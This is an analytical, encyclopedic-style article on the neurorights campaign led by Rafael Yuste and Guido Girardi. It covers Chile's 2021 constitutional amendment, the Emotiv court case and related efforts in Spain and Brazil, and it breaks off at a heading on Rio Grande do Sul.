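# Guido Girardi, Rafael Yuste and the international campaign for neurorights

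## Rafael Yuste, Guido Girardi and the five proposed neurorights

Neurorights are proposed human rights that would protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology, which includes methods and devices that record or change nervous system activity. Some of these devices sit inside the skull, such as electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease. Others are caps, headbands and earphones sold to people who want to sleep better or meditate. A device of either kind is a brain–computer interface if it links brain activity to a computer. Rafael Yuste, a Spanish neuroscientist at Columbia University in New York, developed the best-known list of neurorights, which has five entries. Guido Girardi, a Chilean politician, led the effort to write the idea into his country's constitution, which Chile amended in 2021.

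Girardi is a doctor who sat in Chile's Senate until 2022. He had earlier steered through a law requiring food companies to put health warnings on junk food, and dozens of countries have since used it as a model. In 2011 he founded Congreso Futuro, a yearly Senate-backed public forum on science and its consequences. Yuste spoke there often, and the two men became close friends.

Yuste trained in medicine in Madrid and has studied brain circuits for almost forty years. He helped launch the BRAIN Initiative, the research programme that President Barack Obama started in 2013 to develop new neurotechnology. Two years later he joined its advisory group. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* quotes him as saying he found "zero effort on the ethical side" there. He pressed for ethical guidelines without success, then left to pursue the matter with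 Sara Goering, a bioethicist at the University of Washington.

### The mouse experiment and the Morningside Group

Yuste traces his worry to one night after an experiment on mice. His laboratory had used lasers to activate groups of neurons in the visual cortex, and the mice behaved as if they saw images that were not there. He told Spain's Senado (2024), the upper house of parliament, in effect that the team had turned the animal into a puppet. The team celebrated during the day, but that night he lay awake with what he calls his "Oppenheimer moment", because scientists may eventually be able to do to people whatever they can do to mice.

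Luis Carrillo-Reid, Yuste and colleagues published the behavioural result in the journal *Cell* in July 2019, as *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*. Their mice had learned to lick when they saw one striped pattern and to hold back when they saw another. Neurons in the visual cortex tend to fire in groups, and a few members of a group can set off the rest. The researchers made neurons sensitive to light and aimed a laser at just two of these trigger cells. The mice then licked as they had learned to, even with no pattern on the screen. When the laser hit unrelated neurons during the task, the animals performed worse.

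That is a remarkable degree of control, but "puppet" overstates it. The team triggered one response that the mice already knew, and licking cannot show what an animal sees. The dates are also imprecise. In December 2024, Yuste said the experiment had happened ten years earlier, and La Prensa's *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, an interview from August 2026, also gives "ten years". The *Cell* paper came out two years after the meeting that the sleepless night supposedly led to. The laboratory may have seen the effect long before it published, or Yuste may partly be remembering a 2016 paper in *Science*, in which the same group used light to bind neurons into an artificial ensemble but did not test behaviour.

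The meeting took place in May 2017 on Columbia's Morningside campus, with money from the US National Science Foundation. About 25 neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers attended for three days, including staff from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel. They called themselves the Morningside Group. Yuste and Goering (2017) presented the group's conclusions in *Nature* that November, in *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*. They wrote that existing ethical codes for research were insufficient and that some protections should be added to international human rights treaties. To campaign for such protections, Yuste later founded the NeuroRights Foundation with Jared Genser, a human rights lawyer known for defending political prisoners, and the entrepreneur Jamie Daves.

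### What each right would do

Mental privacy, the most developed of the five proposed rights, would bar anyone from decoding a person's brain activity without that person's consent. In the 2017 article, Yuste and Goering proposed that companies should not hold a person's neural data (information obtained by measuring nervous system activity) unless that person had opted in through a procedure that specified who would use the data, for what and for how long. They also wanted strict limits on its sale, similar to the laws that prohibit trade in human organs. They argued that consent alone would not be enough, because data from many willing people could be used to make good guesses about those who refuse.

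Yuste's example to the Senado was an experiment in Sydney in which, he said, researchers put an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records electrical signals through the scalp, on 19 volunteers and decoded 40 to 50 per cent of the words they were thinking. He added that in a video a computer reproduced one man's imagined coffee order almost completely. The work that fits this description is *DeWave* (2023), by Yiqun Duan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney. The university reported 29 participants, and they were silently reading set passages, which are much easier to decode than free thought. The "40 per cent" is a score for how many single words in the output match the reference text. It was about 41 when the software used eye-tracking to locate the start of each word, and about 20 without it. A year later, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues found in *Are EEG-to-Text Models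 Working?* that models of this type could score about as well on random noise as on brain recordings. The usual test had given the software the correct preceding words as it produced each new one.

Other non-invasive methods do better. At the University of Texas at Austin, Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth built a decoder that turns functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans into text and captures the gist of a story a person hears or imagines. It needed many hours of training on each person, and it failed when participants silently named animals instead of cooperating, according to Scientific American. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour. That year Jarod Lévy and colleagues at Meta also decoded sentences from 35 volunteers as they typed. Their software got 32 per cent of characters wrong on average with magnetoencephalography, which requires a large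 machine in a shielded room, and 19 per cent wrong for the best participants. It got 67 per cent wrong with EEG, the method consumer headsets use. The technology Yuste worries about therefore exists in laboratories, but his example overstates what a cap can do.

Brain data can do harm even if current software decodes it poorly, because a company can keep a recording until better software arrives. For a study of consumer products, the foundation's researchers read the user agreements and privacy policies of 30 companies. Yuste told the senators that all 30 took ownership of their customers' brain data and that 29 gave themselves permission to sell it. The foundation's published report, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), by Genser, Stephen Damianos and Yuste, is milder. It found that 29 companies had access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limit, and that roughly two-thirds had terms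 allowing them to share data with third parties in some circumstances. These findings cover only what companies reserve the right to do, since nobody audited their practices.

The second right, to personal identity, would bar the use of neurotechnology to alter someone's personality or sense of self. Yuste's example is deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes reduce tremor. He says it also changes some patients' personalities, and relatives ask the doctor why grandfather becomes another person when the device is on. The 2017 article describes a documented case of a man who had used a stimulator to treat depression for seven years and could no longer tell whether an inappropriate remark came from the device, the illness or himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure … frankly, who I am," he told a focus group.

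Researchers dispute how often this happens. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, searched more than 1,500 articles and found a critical lack of primary studies behind the claim. These patients also agreed to the operation, and many benefit from it, so a prohibition would be a poor fit. Consent forms that cover effects on mood and personality as well as the risks of surgery would help them, and the Morningside Group also asked for such forms.

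The right to free will would require a person's decisions to arise in their own brain, without influence from external neurotechnology. Yuste wants lawmakers to prohibit the kind of manipulation he practised on mice before anyone can do it to people, though he has no human case of it. The 2017 article opens with an invented scenario in which a paralysed man is annoyed with the research team, his robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant, and he wonders whether his irritation was the cause. An interface that auto-completes a half-formed intention is a nearer prospect. Both cases concern who is responsible for an action, not outside control, and the right as Yuste states it does little to resolve that question.

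Fair access to mental augmentation would forbid very little, but it would oblige governments to distribute enhancement justly, so that the rich or well connected do not gain better memories than everyone else. Yuste considers enhancement inevitable and cites a study from Boston in which, he says, magnetic paddles held over the head raised volunteers' memory by 30 per cent. The closest match is a 2022 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* by Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues at Boston University, who used weak alternating electric currents, not magnets. They gave 150 people aged 65 to 88 real or sham stimulation for 20 minutes on four consecutive days while the participants memorised lists of words. One protocol mainly improved working memory and another mainly long-term memory, so a single figure of 30 per cent does not describe the result. The gains were still there a month later. People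 with lower cognitive function at the start gained most, so the study is better evidence for treating decline in old age than for enhancing healthy adults.

The last right, protection from bias, has changed in meaning. In 2017 the group worried that prejudice in algorithms, such as advertising software that showed women lower-paid jobs than men, might carry over into neural devices. Its remedy was to give likely users, especially marginalised ones, a say in design. By 2024 Yuste was instead describing biased information that a device writes into the brain and that the person mistakes for his or her own thinking. His evidence is again the mice, which behaved the same way whether the image came from the screen or the laser, but it is a long inference from a mouse's licking to a human belief.

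### From four priorities to five rights

Yuste presents the five rights as the Morningside Group's proposal, and a writer in Telos, a Spanish magazine, also dates all five to the group's 2017 meeting. The *Nature* article from that year has four headings: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. Yuste later made five by separating agency from identity, but the larger change was to the proposals' legal character. The article used the word "neurorights" only for identity and agency. It described a right to keep neural data private, but it proposed guidelines to limit augmentation technology and design countermeasures against bias. In the later list, the limits on augmentation were replaced by a right to share in it.

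The names of the rights also vary. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* gives the foundation's list, which starts with free will and includes a right to "personal identity". Yuste called this right "mental integrity" when he spoke to the Spanish senators, then explained that he meant personality and the self.

*Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed a separate list of four possible new rights in April 2017, before the Morningside meeting, arguing that existing human rights might not be enough. Yuste has said that his group coined the term "neurorights". In *On Neurorights* (2021), Ienca credits the term to a companion article that he and Roberto Andorno also published in April 2017, and the dates support his account.

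| Concern | Yuste and Goering, 2017 | Yuste's later list | Ienca and Andorno, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to brain data | Privacy and consent | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Continuity of the self | Agency and identity | Personal identity | Psychological continuity |
| Control over one's own mind | Agency and identity | Free will | Cognitive liberty |
| Harmful manipulation of mental activity | Part of agency and identity | No separate right | Mental integrity |
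| Unequal enhancement | Augmentation | Fair access to mental augmentation | No separate right |
| Prejudice in devices | Bias | Protection from bias | No separate right |

Ienca and Andorno kept to protecting the individual mind and did not address the distribution of neurotechnology or algorithmic fairness. For a legislator, cognitive liberty also differs from Yuste's free will because it covers the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology, a choice that a court could recognise. Free will, as Ienca points out, is a thesis about what human beings are capable of, and it is unclear how anyone derives a legal entitlement from it.

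### Whether new rights are needed

Many legal scholars doubt that new rights are needed. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights already covers privacy in article 12 and freedom of thought in article 18, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom of thought admits no limitation. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity. In Spain, Herrán Ortiz's *A vueltas con los neuroderechos* (2023) asks whether a new catalogue of rights answers a need or a whim, and Miranda Gonçalves's *La batalla legal de los neuroderechos* (2025) weighs new rights against reinterpreting existing ones. The legal philosopher Christoph Bublitz accepts that the proposals reflect genuine concerns but argues that existing rights can deal with many of them, according to *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article on brain–computer interfaces that itself uses the neurorights framework.

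This reflects a worry about rights inflation, that people may start to regard all human rights as slogans if every desirable thing becomes one. Ienca takes the worry seriously even though he co-wrote one of the lists. By default, he treats neurorights as updated readings of existing rights, and he demands a specific justification before calling any of them new. Fair access and protection from bias seem least able to meet that demand. Campaigners already invoke protection from algorithmic bias in finance and on websites, where no brain device is involved.

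Vagueness is also a practical problem, as Yuste's own remarks show. In the same hearing he suggested that future candidates for national leadership might have their brains scanned for signs of aggression, and might fail the test. He called himself naive about politics and left the decision to legislators. But a right to mental privacy would seem to rule out a compulsory scan, and his list includes no criteria for when the state may override that right.

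The Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora attacks the premise that neural data are special. In his newspaper column *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), he asks why they should cause such concern and whether anyone can trace them to an individual, as with DNA. That is a good question about anonymous research data, but it has less force against consumer companies, because a firm that sells a headset through a user account knows whose brain it is recording. The danger there is what the recording may reveal about the customer.

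Yuste answers the sceptics partly by arguing that the law has a gap. He told the Senado that no human right protects the self, because nobody had imagined that technology could change it. This is an overstatement, since the European Court of Human Rights already treats personal identity as part of the right to private life. His argument about timing is stronger. When the Basque senator Mario Zubiaga objected that Instagram can already predict what people want without looking inside their heads, Yuste agreed and said this was the result of regulating the internet too late. Neurotechnology has not yet spread, so legislators can still act before it does. He also thinks rights will outlast rules about particular devices, because devices change faster than parliaments can keep up.

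Yuste is flexible about the legal form. He described neurorights to the senators as new human rights or as an extension of existing ones, and the second description is close to what his critics want. His co-founder, Genser, is even closer to their position. He told Scientific American that a new treaty is unnecessary because, if UN experts read mental privacy into the privacy clause of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, more than 170 states would have to protect it at home. Yuste would still prefer a dedicated treaty, with an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy.

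## From Congreso Futuro to Chile's constitution

Chile put neurorights into law by amending its constitution, a process that began at Girardi's forum, Congreso Futuro, where Yuste spoke in January 2018, two months after the *Nature* article appeared. According to *Neurorights in Chile*, the Neurorights Foundation's timeline of the campaign, Yuste met Girardi in January 2019 to explore a pilot amendment. On 7 October 2020, Girardi and four other senators introduced two bills, one to amend the constitution and another, the neuroprotection bill, to set detailed rules. Only the constitutional amendment became law, a year later, as Law 21.383.

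It is unclear how many times Yuste visited the forum. In December 2020 Girardi told the Senate that Yuste had come three times and had raised the alarm on the second visit, according to the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's record of the amendment, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). Senator Kenneth Pugh traced the discussion to a session of the forum in San Pedro de Atacama, in the northern desert. Only Yuste's 2018 talk and a 2021 video appearance have firm dates.

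Yuste told Spain's senators in December 2024 that his first invitation had been a fluke. In *Congreso Futuro democratizes knowledge and serves as a barometer of the future* (2026), an interview for Marca Chile, the body that promotes the country's image, Girardi called Chile's lead in neurorights "a direct result of Congreso Futuro". Both accounts can be right, because a forum that invites about a hundred thinkers a year will produce some lucky meetings. Few such meetings lead to a constitutional amendment, but this one did because Girardi, the host, was also a senator and chaired the Future Committee, which would examine the bills.

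### What Yuste and Girardi told the Senate

The five senators came from both government and opposition. Their motion justifying the amendment shows Yuste's influence: it mentions his lecture at the forum and lists his five rights. A few pages later, it gives the new right only four elements, taken from the 2017 article, and treats free will as part of identity. The senators had copied both of Yuste's lists without reconciling them.

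The Future Committee discussed the two bills together in four sessions between 26 October and 30 November 2020. Yuste told its members that the amendment would bring neurorights under the constitution's guarantee of physical and psychological integrity, and the neuroprotection bill would then apply what he called the medical model. Under that model, any device that connects a brain to a computer would count as a medical device, even if a shop sold it as consumer electronics, and neural data would have the same protection as an organ. Without the bill, he said, only consumer law would cover such a sale, and that law protects buyers very little.

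Yuste used the transplant comparison again when Lorena Echeverría, who runs a philosophy programme in Concepción, asked how access to enhancement could be made fair. He answered that doctors allocate organs on medical grounds, not by wealth, and put the neediest patients first when organs are scarce. He said medical panels could do the same with enhancement. The comparison is weaker here, because a transplant list ranks people by how ill they are, while enhancement is mostly for people who are not ill. Senator Rabindranath Quinteros saw another gap, which was that people might hand over the functions of their brains, even remotely, without handing over the organ itself.

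Girardi's reasons had as much to do with the internet as with neuroscience. He told the committee that platforms such as Facebook and Google already used personal data to predict and steer behaviour, citing Cambridge Analytica, Tinder and Pokémon Go. He described artificial intelligence as an engine that ran on data and said human brains were becoming its oil wells. Like Yuste, he wanted legislators to act before neurotechnology reached the market.

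At the first hearing, he predicted that the project would probably become a model for other countries, and he proposed promoting it in Latin America through a regional body and then perhaps at the United Nations. President Sebastián Piñera later offered to take it to Prosur, a forum of South American governments.

Yuste described the state of the technology more carefully than Girardi did. He told the committee that no neurotechnology product then on sale gave cause for concern, although Facebook was developing a device to type words from thought. Girardi told the full Senate that neurotechnology could already read the unconscious and that Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had built an interface that sent thoughts from one brain to another. Another senator, Jaime Quintana, repeated the brain-to-brain claim. But according to the senators' own motion, the device Neuralink had shown that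 August was a wireless implant recording from a pig. Girardi also overstated Yuste's role in the BRAIN project by introducing him as the director of the project and its 750 research centres.

### The objection about consent

The first version of the amendment barred anyone from using technology to "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's integrity without due consent. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector at the Universidad Católica del Maule, pointed out that under this wording someone could lawfully disturb a person's integrity with consent. She also asked about people with intellectual disabilities who cannot give valid consent.

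Yuste replied that the clause left it to legislation to set the requirements for consent, and that the neuroprotection bill would set them at the level required in medicine. He contrasted the weak consent people give to an app with the stronger kind a hospital must obtain. Girardi agreed about apps, whose terms are so long that nobody reads them.

A medical standard would answer half of the objection by stopping a company from hiding permission in its terms of use, but a well-informed adult could still agree to something harmful. Quinteros later told the Senate that even consent could not justify outside control of a mind except for strictly medical purposes. Muñoz raised the word "disturb" again at a later session, and the committee eventually dropped the whole prohibition, including that word.

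### From the first clause to Law 21.383

The Senate approved the idea of an amendment on 16 December 2020 by 37 votes to none. Three rival wordings followed in January. Girardi wanted a stronger clause that declared the brain inviolable and allowed access to neural activity only where the law provided for it and the person consented. Senator Juan Antonio Coloma proposed to protect identity and freedom from being altered by medical interventions. Piñera's government proposed a single sentence about science serving people, with no mention of the brain.

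Advisers to the government and the senators merged the three. They kept the government's sentence almost intact and added an instruction to future legislators and a reference to brain activity. The Senate passed this version on 21 April 2021 with 39 votes. Its instruction to legislators was only to work towards protecting brain activity. The final text, which Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák reproduce in a journal editorial, requires them to protect it and adds "restrictions" to the list of things they must regulate.

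| | First proposal, October 2020 | Law 21.383, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Physical and psychological integrity lets people enjoy their identity and freedom | Science and technology serve people and respect life and physical and psychological integrity |
| Prohibition | Nobody may use technology to alter a person's integrity without consent | None |
| Consent | Necessary, on terms set by law | No mention |
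| Brain activity and data | No mention | Legislation must give both special protection |
| Task for legislators | Define consent and any limits on the right | Set requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people |

On the day of the April vote, Girardi told the Senate that the Morningside Group had written the entire amendment. That may be roughly true of the first proposal, but it cannot be true of the text the senators were voting on. Yuste told the committee, more modestly, that a team at Chile's Pontificia Universidad Católica had developed the idea with foreign scientists, and that he had helped to channel their work.

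Some of the foundation's dates conflict with other sources. Its timeline dates the committee's approval of the amendment to 17 December 2020, but the committee had already reported its approval on 4 December. Another version of the page, the Neurorights Foundation's *NeuroRights in Chile*, correctly dates the Senate vote to 16 December. Both versions date the vote in the Chamber of Deputies to 22 September 2021. The first version dates the president's signature to 25 October, but that is when the official gazette published the law, which López Silva and Madrid (2022) date to 14 October.

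The entry for 29 September 2021 contains a more serious error. It records the approval of a law "establishing the rights to personal identity, free will and mental privacy", but Chile has no such law. The entry probably refers to the Senate's acceptance of the deputies' changes to the amendment, which does not name any of these rights.

Of Yuste's five rights, only mental privacy is recognisable in the new paragraph, which requires legislators to protect information drawn from the brain. Identity and freedom appeared in the first proposal, but neither word is in the new paragraph. Fair access to enhancement and protection from bias appeared only in the motion's explanatory pages.

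Yuste nonetheless endorsed the compromise and said it made the reform more precise. He had earlier told the committee that "psychological integrity" should cover privacy, freedom, consent, dignity and identity together, and that legislation should then spell them out. A judge could read the clause that way, but its wording does not require this.

### The unfinished neuroprotection bill

That left most of the development of the new right to the second bill. *Neuroderecho analisis de la ley no 21383* explains that the bill would do this within health law, by amending the statutes on patients' rights and on scientific research with human beings.

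Chilean researchers welcomed the aim but found problems in the draft. Pedro Maldonado, who heads the neuroscience department at the Universidad de Chile, warned that it defined neural data by the activity of neurons, so a company could escape the law by measuring blood flow instead, as fMRI does. He also thought scientists could not meet the duty to list every possible cognitive and emotional effect on a consent form, and he asked what the state's duty to ensure "equitable access" would mean and how anyone would verify it.

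Abel Wajnerman, a philosopher of neuroscience, asked whether mental privacy would be absolute or whether a court order could override it. A judge might order a scan if brain data are like any other personal information, but if they are more like testimony, a compulsory scan would violate the right not to incriminate oneself. Andrés Varela, a lawyer, wanted the bill to cover police and employers as well as medicine, because people cannot consent freely when the person asking has power over them. Girardi promised to include Varela's points.

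Eduardo Hebel, the rector of the Universidad de la Frontera, worried about the bill's effect on research. He said the existing law on patients' rights had made ethics committees so strict that clinical trials had moved abroad. Girardi replied that the bill should balance research with respect for patients, but did not say how.

The Senate passed the neuroprotection bill in December 2021 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it stalled. It appears to still be pending in 2026. Chile's constitution therefore requires rules for neurotechnology that the country has not enacted. The medical model remains a proposal, even though the Neurorights Foundation says at the top of its page that Chile "passes a Neurorights law" as well as an amendment.

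### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi brought the first test case himself. He bought an Insight, a wireless headset with EEG sensors made by the American company Emotiv, created an account and accepted the terms. Emotiv stored his brain data in its cloud, but his free licence did not let him export the recordings.

He then filed a *recurso de protección*, a fast procedure for people who believe someone is violating their constitutional rights. The 2020 motion had cited access to this procedure as a reason for putting the amendment where it is. Girardi argued that Emotiv had infringed his psychological integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He said that hackers might steal the data, that others might identify him from it or reuse it without permission, and that the company could keep it for research even after he closed his account. Emotiv answered that he had agreed to its terms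 and had shown no actual harm.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the headset. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the device's sale and data handling complied with Chilean rules. The court did not ban the product or award damages, and the judgment binds only the parties.

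The ruling only partly put the amendment into practice, although the foundation presents it as the moment when Chile did so. The judges cited Law 21.383 and reasoned that the state must take special care with technologies that reach into the mind. But they found violations of two older guarantees, integrity and privacy, both in article 19. The constitution protected psychological integrity long before 2021 and has expressly protected personal data since 2018. The court also relied on existing research law, under which general acceptance of a product's terms does not count as consent to scientific research.

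A well-argued privacy claim could therefore have led to the same deletion order without the amendment. The new clause gave the judges a reason to treat brain data as more sensitive than other data, which may have mattered, since the lower court had dismissed the case. It is impossible to tell how much it mattered from one judgment that rests on so many grounds.

The ruling does fit an argument from the committee hearings. Paulina Ramos, a bioethics professor, had asked why the amendment belonged with the right to life and integrity rather than privacy. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who advised the senators, replied that reading someone's mind violates privacy, but making that person want something attacks integrity. Emotiv's headset only records brain activity, but the court still found a breach of integrity, giving the term a wider meaning than Colombara's distinction requires.

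### Political prestige and legal protection

Some critics think the reform did more to help politicians than to protect people's brains, and they can cite remarks from the Senate debates. Senator Iván Moreira said he wanted to be part of history. Carolina Goic, one of the amendment's sponsors, called Chile a small country with a big voice and asked colleagues to value what a poorly regarded Senate had achieved. Ricardo Lagos Weber admitted that the reform would probably not repair the "paupérrima" (wretched) image of politics, but thought it showed politicians could look ahead.

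The amendment was also easy to support. It imposed no immediate duty on any company, and the committee's attendance lists include no neurotechnology firm that might have objected. The country was about to elect a convention to write a new constitution, and José Miguel Insulza said he expected the current one to be gone within two years. Voters rejected two replacement drafts, in 2022 and 2023, and the clause stayed in force.

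Even some senators who voted for the bill questioned whether it was legally necessary. Francisco Huenchumilla pointed out that the constitution already protected psychological integrity and asked the committee to hear constitutional scholars. Insulza at first abstained, then followed Huenchumilla in voting for the bill. Quinteros told the Senate that some people found it contradictory to add a right when the state could not enforce existing ones. Zaror Miralles and colleagues note that the bill's intellectual basis was narrow, as its legislative history leads back to one short article in *Nature* and to Yuste, its main promoter.

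Defenders answer that a constitution should state principles and leave the details to legislation. Andrés Couve, the science minister and a neuroscientist, used this argument to defend the government's shorter wording. Lorena Donoso, a professor of law and technology, thought a clause not tied to a particular device would cover unforeseen inventions. Being early also has some value. Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, calls Chile the pioneer in regulating neurorights, and a court has since ordered a company to delete a user's brain data.

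This was a reasonable defence of a first step in 2021. It gets weaker the longer the deputies go without acting on the neuroprotection bill, because the clause relies on legislation to protect people. A Chilean who buys a headset today and dislikes what the manufacturer does with the recordings still has to go to court, as Girardi did.

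## Promotion in Spain, Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia

Girardi predicted at the first Senate hearing that Chile's amendment would become a model for other countries, and in August 2026 he told Marca Chile that the legislation "has been adopted as a model around the world." He, Yuste or their allies have promoted neurorights in Spain, Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia. The clearest binding result in those countries is an amendment to the constitution of one Brazilian state.

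### Spain's Charter of Digital Rights

The Spanish government published its Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021, three months before Chile's amendment became law. The charter shares a source with the Chilean text, Law 21.383, but is not a copy of it, since Yuste had told Chile's senators in 2020 that Spain was already preparing the charter. Ricard Martínez, who directs a privacy chair at the University of Valencia, writes on the government site datos.gob.es (2026) that the five neurorights inspired the charter's treatment of the subject.

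The charter's wording supports him. Its section on neurotechnology allows legislation to regulate its use on people to guarantee control over one's own identity, freedom in making decisions, and the confidentiality of brain data. Such laws may also ensure that biased or incomplete information does not distort decisions based on neurotechnology. A separate paragraph allows legislators to regulate cognitive enhancement for the sake of equality. All five of Yuste's concerns appear in some form, whereas only mental privacy is recognisable in the Chilean amendment.

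However, the charter is much weaker in law than Chile's constitution. The constitution says that legislation must protect brain activity, while the charter says only that legislation may regulate neurotechnology. The charter also says it has no legal force of its own. Girardi made a company delete recordings with the help of Chile's constitution, but a Spanish customer could not use the charter to do the same.

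The two governments were in touch while they worked on their texts. Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, led the department responsible for the charter. The Neurorights Foundation lists her with Girardi and Yuste, apparently as speakers at a joint event. The foundation gives no date for the event, but its list also includes Adriana Muñoz as president of Chile's Senate and Gabriela Cuevas as president of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments. They held those posts at the same time only between March and November 2020, so the event probably took place around the time Girardi introduced his bills. Their joint appearance does not show which government influenced the other.

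### Yuste before the Spanish Senate

Yuste promoted the Chilean example on 16 December 2024, when he opened a Spanish Senate study of artificial intelligence. He said that four places now legally protected brain activity: Chile, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, Colorado and California. He told the Senate that Chile's senators had decided to make their country the pilot for regulating neurotechnology, and stressed that they had voted unanimously and that Chile had also produced the first court ruling.

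Neither Yuste nor any of the senators mentioned Spain's own charter. Three years after its publication, it seems to have drawn little attention even from legislators discussing what Spain should do about neurorights.

Yuste described two other Spanish efforts. His team had worked with the Spanish data protection agency on extending the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, to brain data. The effort failed because every member state would have had to agree, which he thought could take fifteen years. In February, members of the lower house had invited him to discuss neurotechnology through Oficina C, parliament's science advice office. They agreed that Spain should act, he said, but as far as he knew nothing had happened since.

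The senators were sympathetic. Luis Jesús Uribe-Etxebarria, a Basque nationalist, asked whether the examples of Chile and Rio Grande do Sul meant that the world needed a new charter of human rights. José Entrena, a Socialist, asked what parliament and the government should do immediately. Javier Márquez of the conservative People's Party doubted that consent would be as effective a safeguard as Yuste expected. He said that people give off neural data without being aware of it, and that an employee may not feel free to refuse a headset that an employer presents as a way to reduce stress or fatigue.

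Yuste agreed with Márquez about consent and predicted that neuroscience would force lawyers to rethink it, but he did not say what an employer should be allowed to do. The EU's AI Act already limits employers by prohibiting emotion recognition in workplaces, according to *Neurorights*, a Spanish government page on futuros.gob.es, and it also restricts subliminal manipulation.

When Márquez asked whether legislators should regulate rights or technologies, Yuste again preferred rights. He compared society to an aeroplane that technology companies were flying wherever they liked, and said citizens' rights should set the destination.

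Yuste nonetheless advised Spain to take a different route from Chile's. His father, a former parliamentary lawyer, had told him that trying to amend the Spanish constitution would be madness. Changing its core fundamental rights requires two-thirds majorities in two successive parliaments and then a referendum. Yuste suggested that Spain define neural data in its data protection law and protect them as sensitive personal information, as Colorado and California had done. He offered the medical model in Chile's neuroprotection bill as another possibility, but acknowledged that no country had yet enacted such a law. He also mentioned a law on mental enhancement, an idea he was beginning to discuss with Colorado.

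Spanish legal scholars disagree about how large the gaps in existing law are. Martínez argues that privacy law, the GDPR and the AI Act can already provide essential protections against neurotechnology, though he would welcome further rules. Blasi Casagran (2025), in *Neurotechnology and human rights in Europe*, calls for explicit recognition of cognitive liberty and mental privacy. Neither position requires Spain to amend its constitution, as Chile did.

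Yuste has had more success in Spain with research funding. He told the senators that the national government would contribute 120 million euros and the Madrid region 80 million to Spain Neurotech, a planned national centre. One of its four departments would deal with ethics and human rights.

Girardi's contribution in Spain seems to have been a forum. He told Marca Chile that he had helped to organise a "Congress of the Future" there with SEGIB, the secretariat that serves the Ibero-American countries, and that the king, universities and academies of sciences had attended. He gave no date and did not say whether neurorights were on the programme. He was describing the export of the Congreso Futuro format, which he said had also reached Morocco and which a country can adopt without passing a neurorights law.

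### Cantabria's neural data bill

Cantabria, a region on Spain's north coast, has come closer to binding rules than the national government. In 2025 it introduced the first legislative proposal in Europe to protect neural data explicitly, according to futuros.gob.es. The proposal appears to be part of the region's digital health bill. Joaquín Cayón de las Cuevas, who heads the legal service of Cantabria's health department, spoke on both subjects that November at the Universitat de València seminar *Nuevas tendencias legislativas en salud digital y neurotecnologías* (2025).

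The digital health bill faces opposition over privacy. *Un informe advierte que la Ley de Salud Digital de Cantabria expone* (Agüero, 2026) reported in October on an analysis warning that the bill would expose patients' medical histories to private companies. A group that campaigns for public healthcare said it would seek a challenge in Spain's Constitutional Court if the regional parliament passed the bill unchanged. Protection for brain recordings may therefore depend on a dispute about ordinary health records.

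The bill had not passed by mid-October 2026, and time is also short. *Arranca el curso político en el Parlamento de Cantabria* (Agüero, 2026) reports that the regional parliament will close in April 2027 for elections and that it began its autumn session with eleven laws to deal with in five months.

The bill has no clear link to Chile. The government page presents it as part of a European effort to adapt existing law on data, artificial intelligence and fundamental rights, and does not mention the Chilean amendment.

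### Brazil's federal proposal

In June 2023, 27 Brazilian senators proposed a constitutional amendment known as PEC 29. *Bill outlines protection for mental privacy in the age of neurotech* (Rodrigues, 2024) names the NeuroRights Foundation's proposals and Chile's amendment as the inspirations for PEC 29. Camila Pintarelli, a São Paulo state prosecutor who helped draft it, told Rodrigues that it was time for Brazil to protect the human mind and neural data in its constitution, as Chile had done with Law 21.383.

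The Brazilian drafters followed Chile in proposing a constitutional amendment, but followed its wording less closely. The official record, Senado Federal's *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023), summarises the proposal as adding protection of mental integrity and algorithmic transparency to the list of fundamental rights. Chile's paragraph does not mention algorithms. It singles out brain activity and the information drawn from it, which are absent from the Brazilian summary.

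The sponsors include senators from President Lula's Workers' Party and Hamilton Mourão, who was vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro, so the idea appeals across parties, as it did in Chile. But any constitutional amendment that starts in Brazil's Senate needs the signatures of a third of its members, or at least 27 of 81. The signatures are therefore not evidence that the amendment has anything near the three-fifths majority it would need in two rounds of voting in each house.

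PEC 29 has not come close to a vote. It reached the Constitution and Justice Committee on 26 June 2023, and in August 2026 the Senate's record still showed it waiting for a rapporteur, the senator who examines a proposal and reports on it to the others.

The outcome in Chile differed partly because Girardi chaired the committee that examined his own amendment. In Brazil, the committee's chair appoints the rapporteur, and Davi Alcolumbre, who was chair when Rodrigues wrote, was not among the sponsors. Even with many sponsors, the proposal could stall because none of them controlled its timetable.

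### The amendment in Rio Grande do Sul

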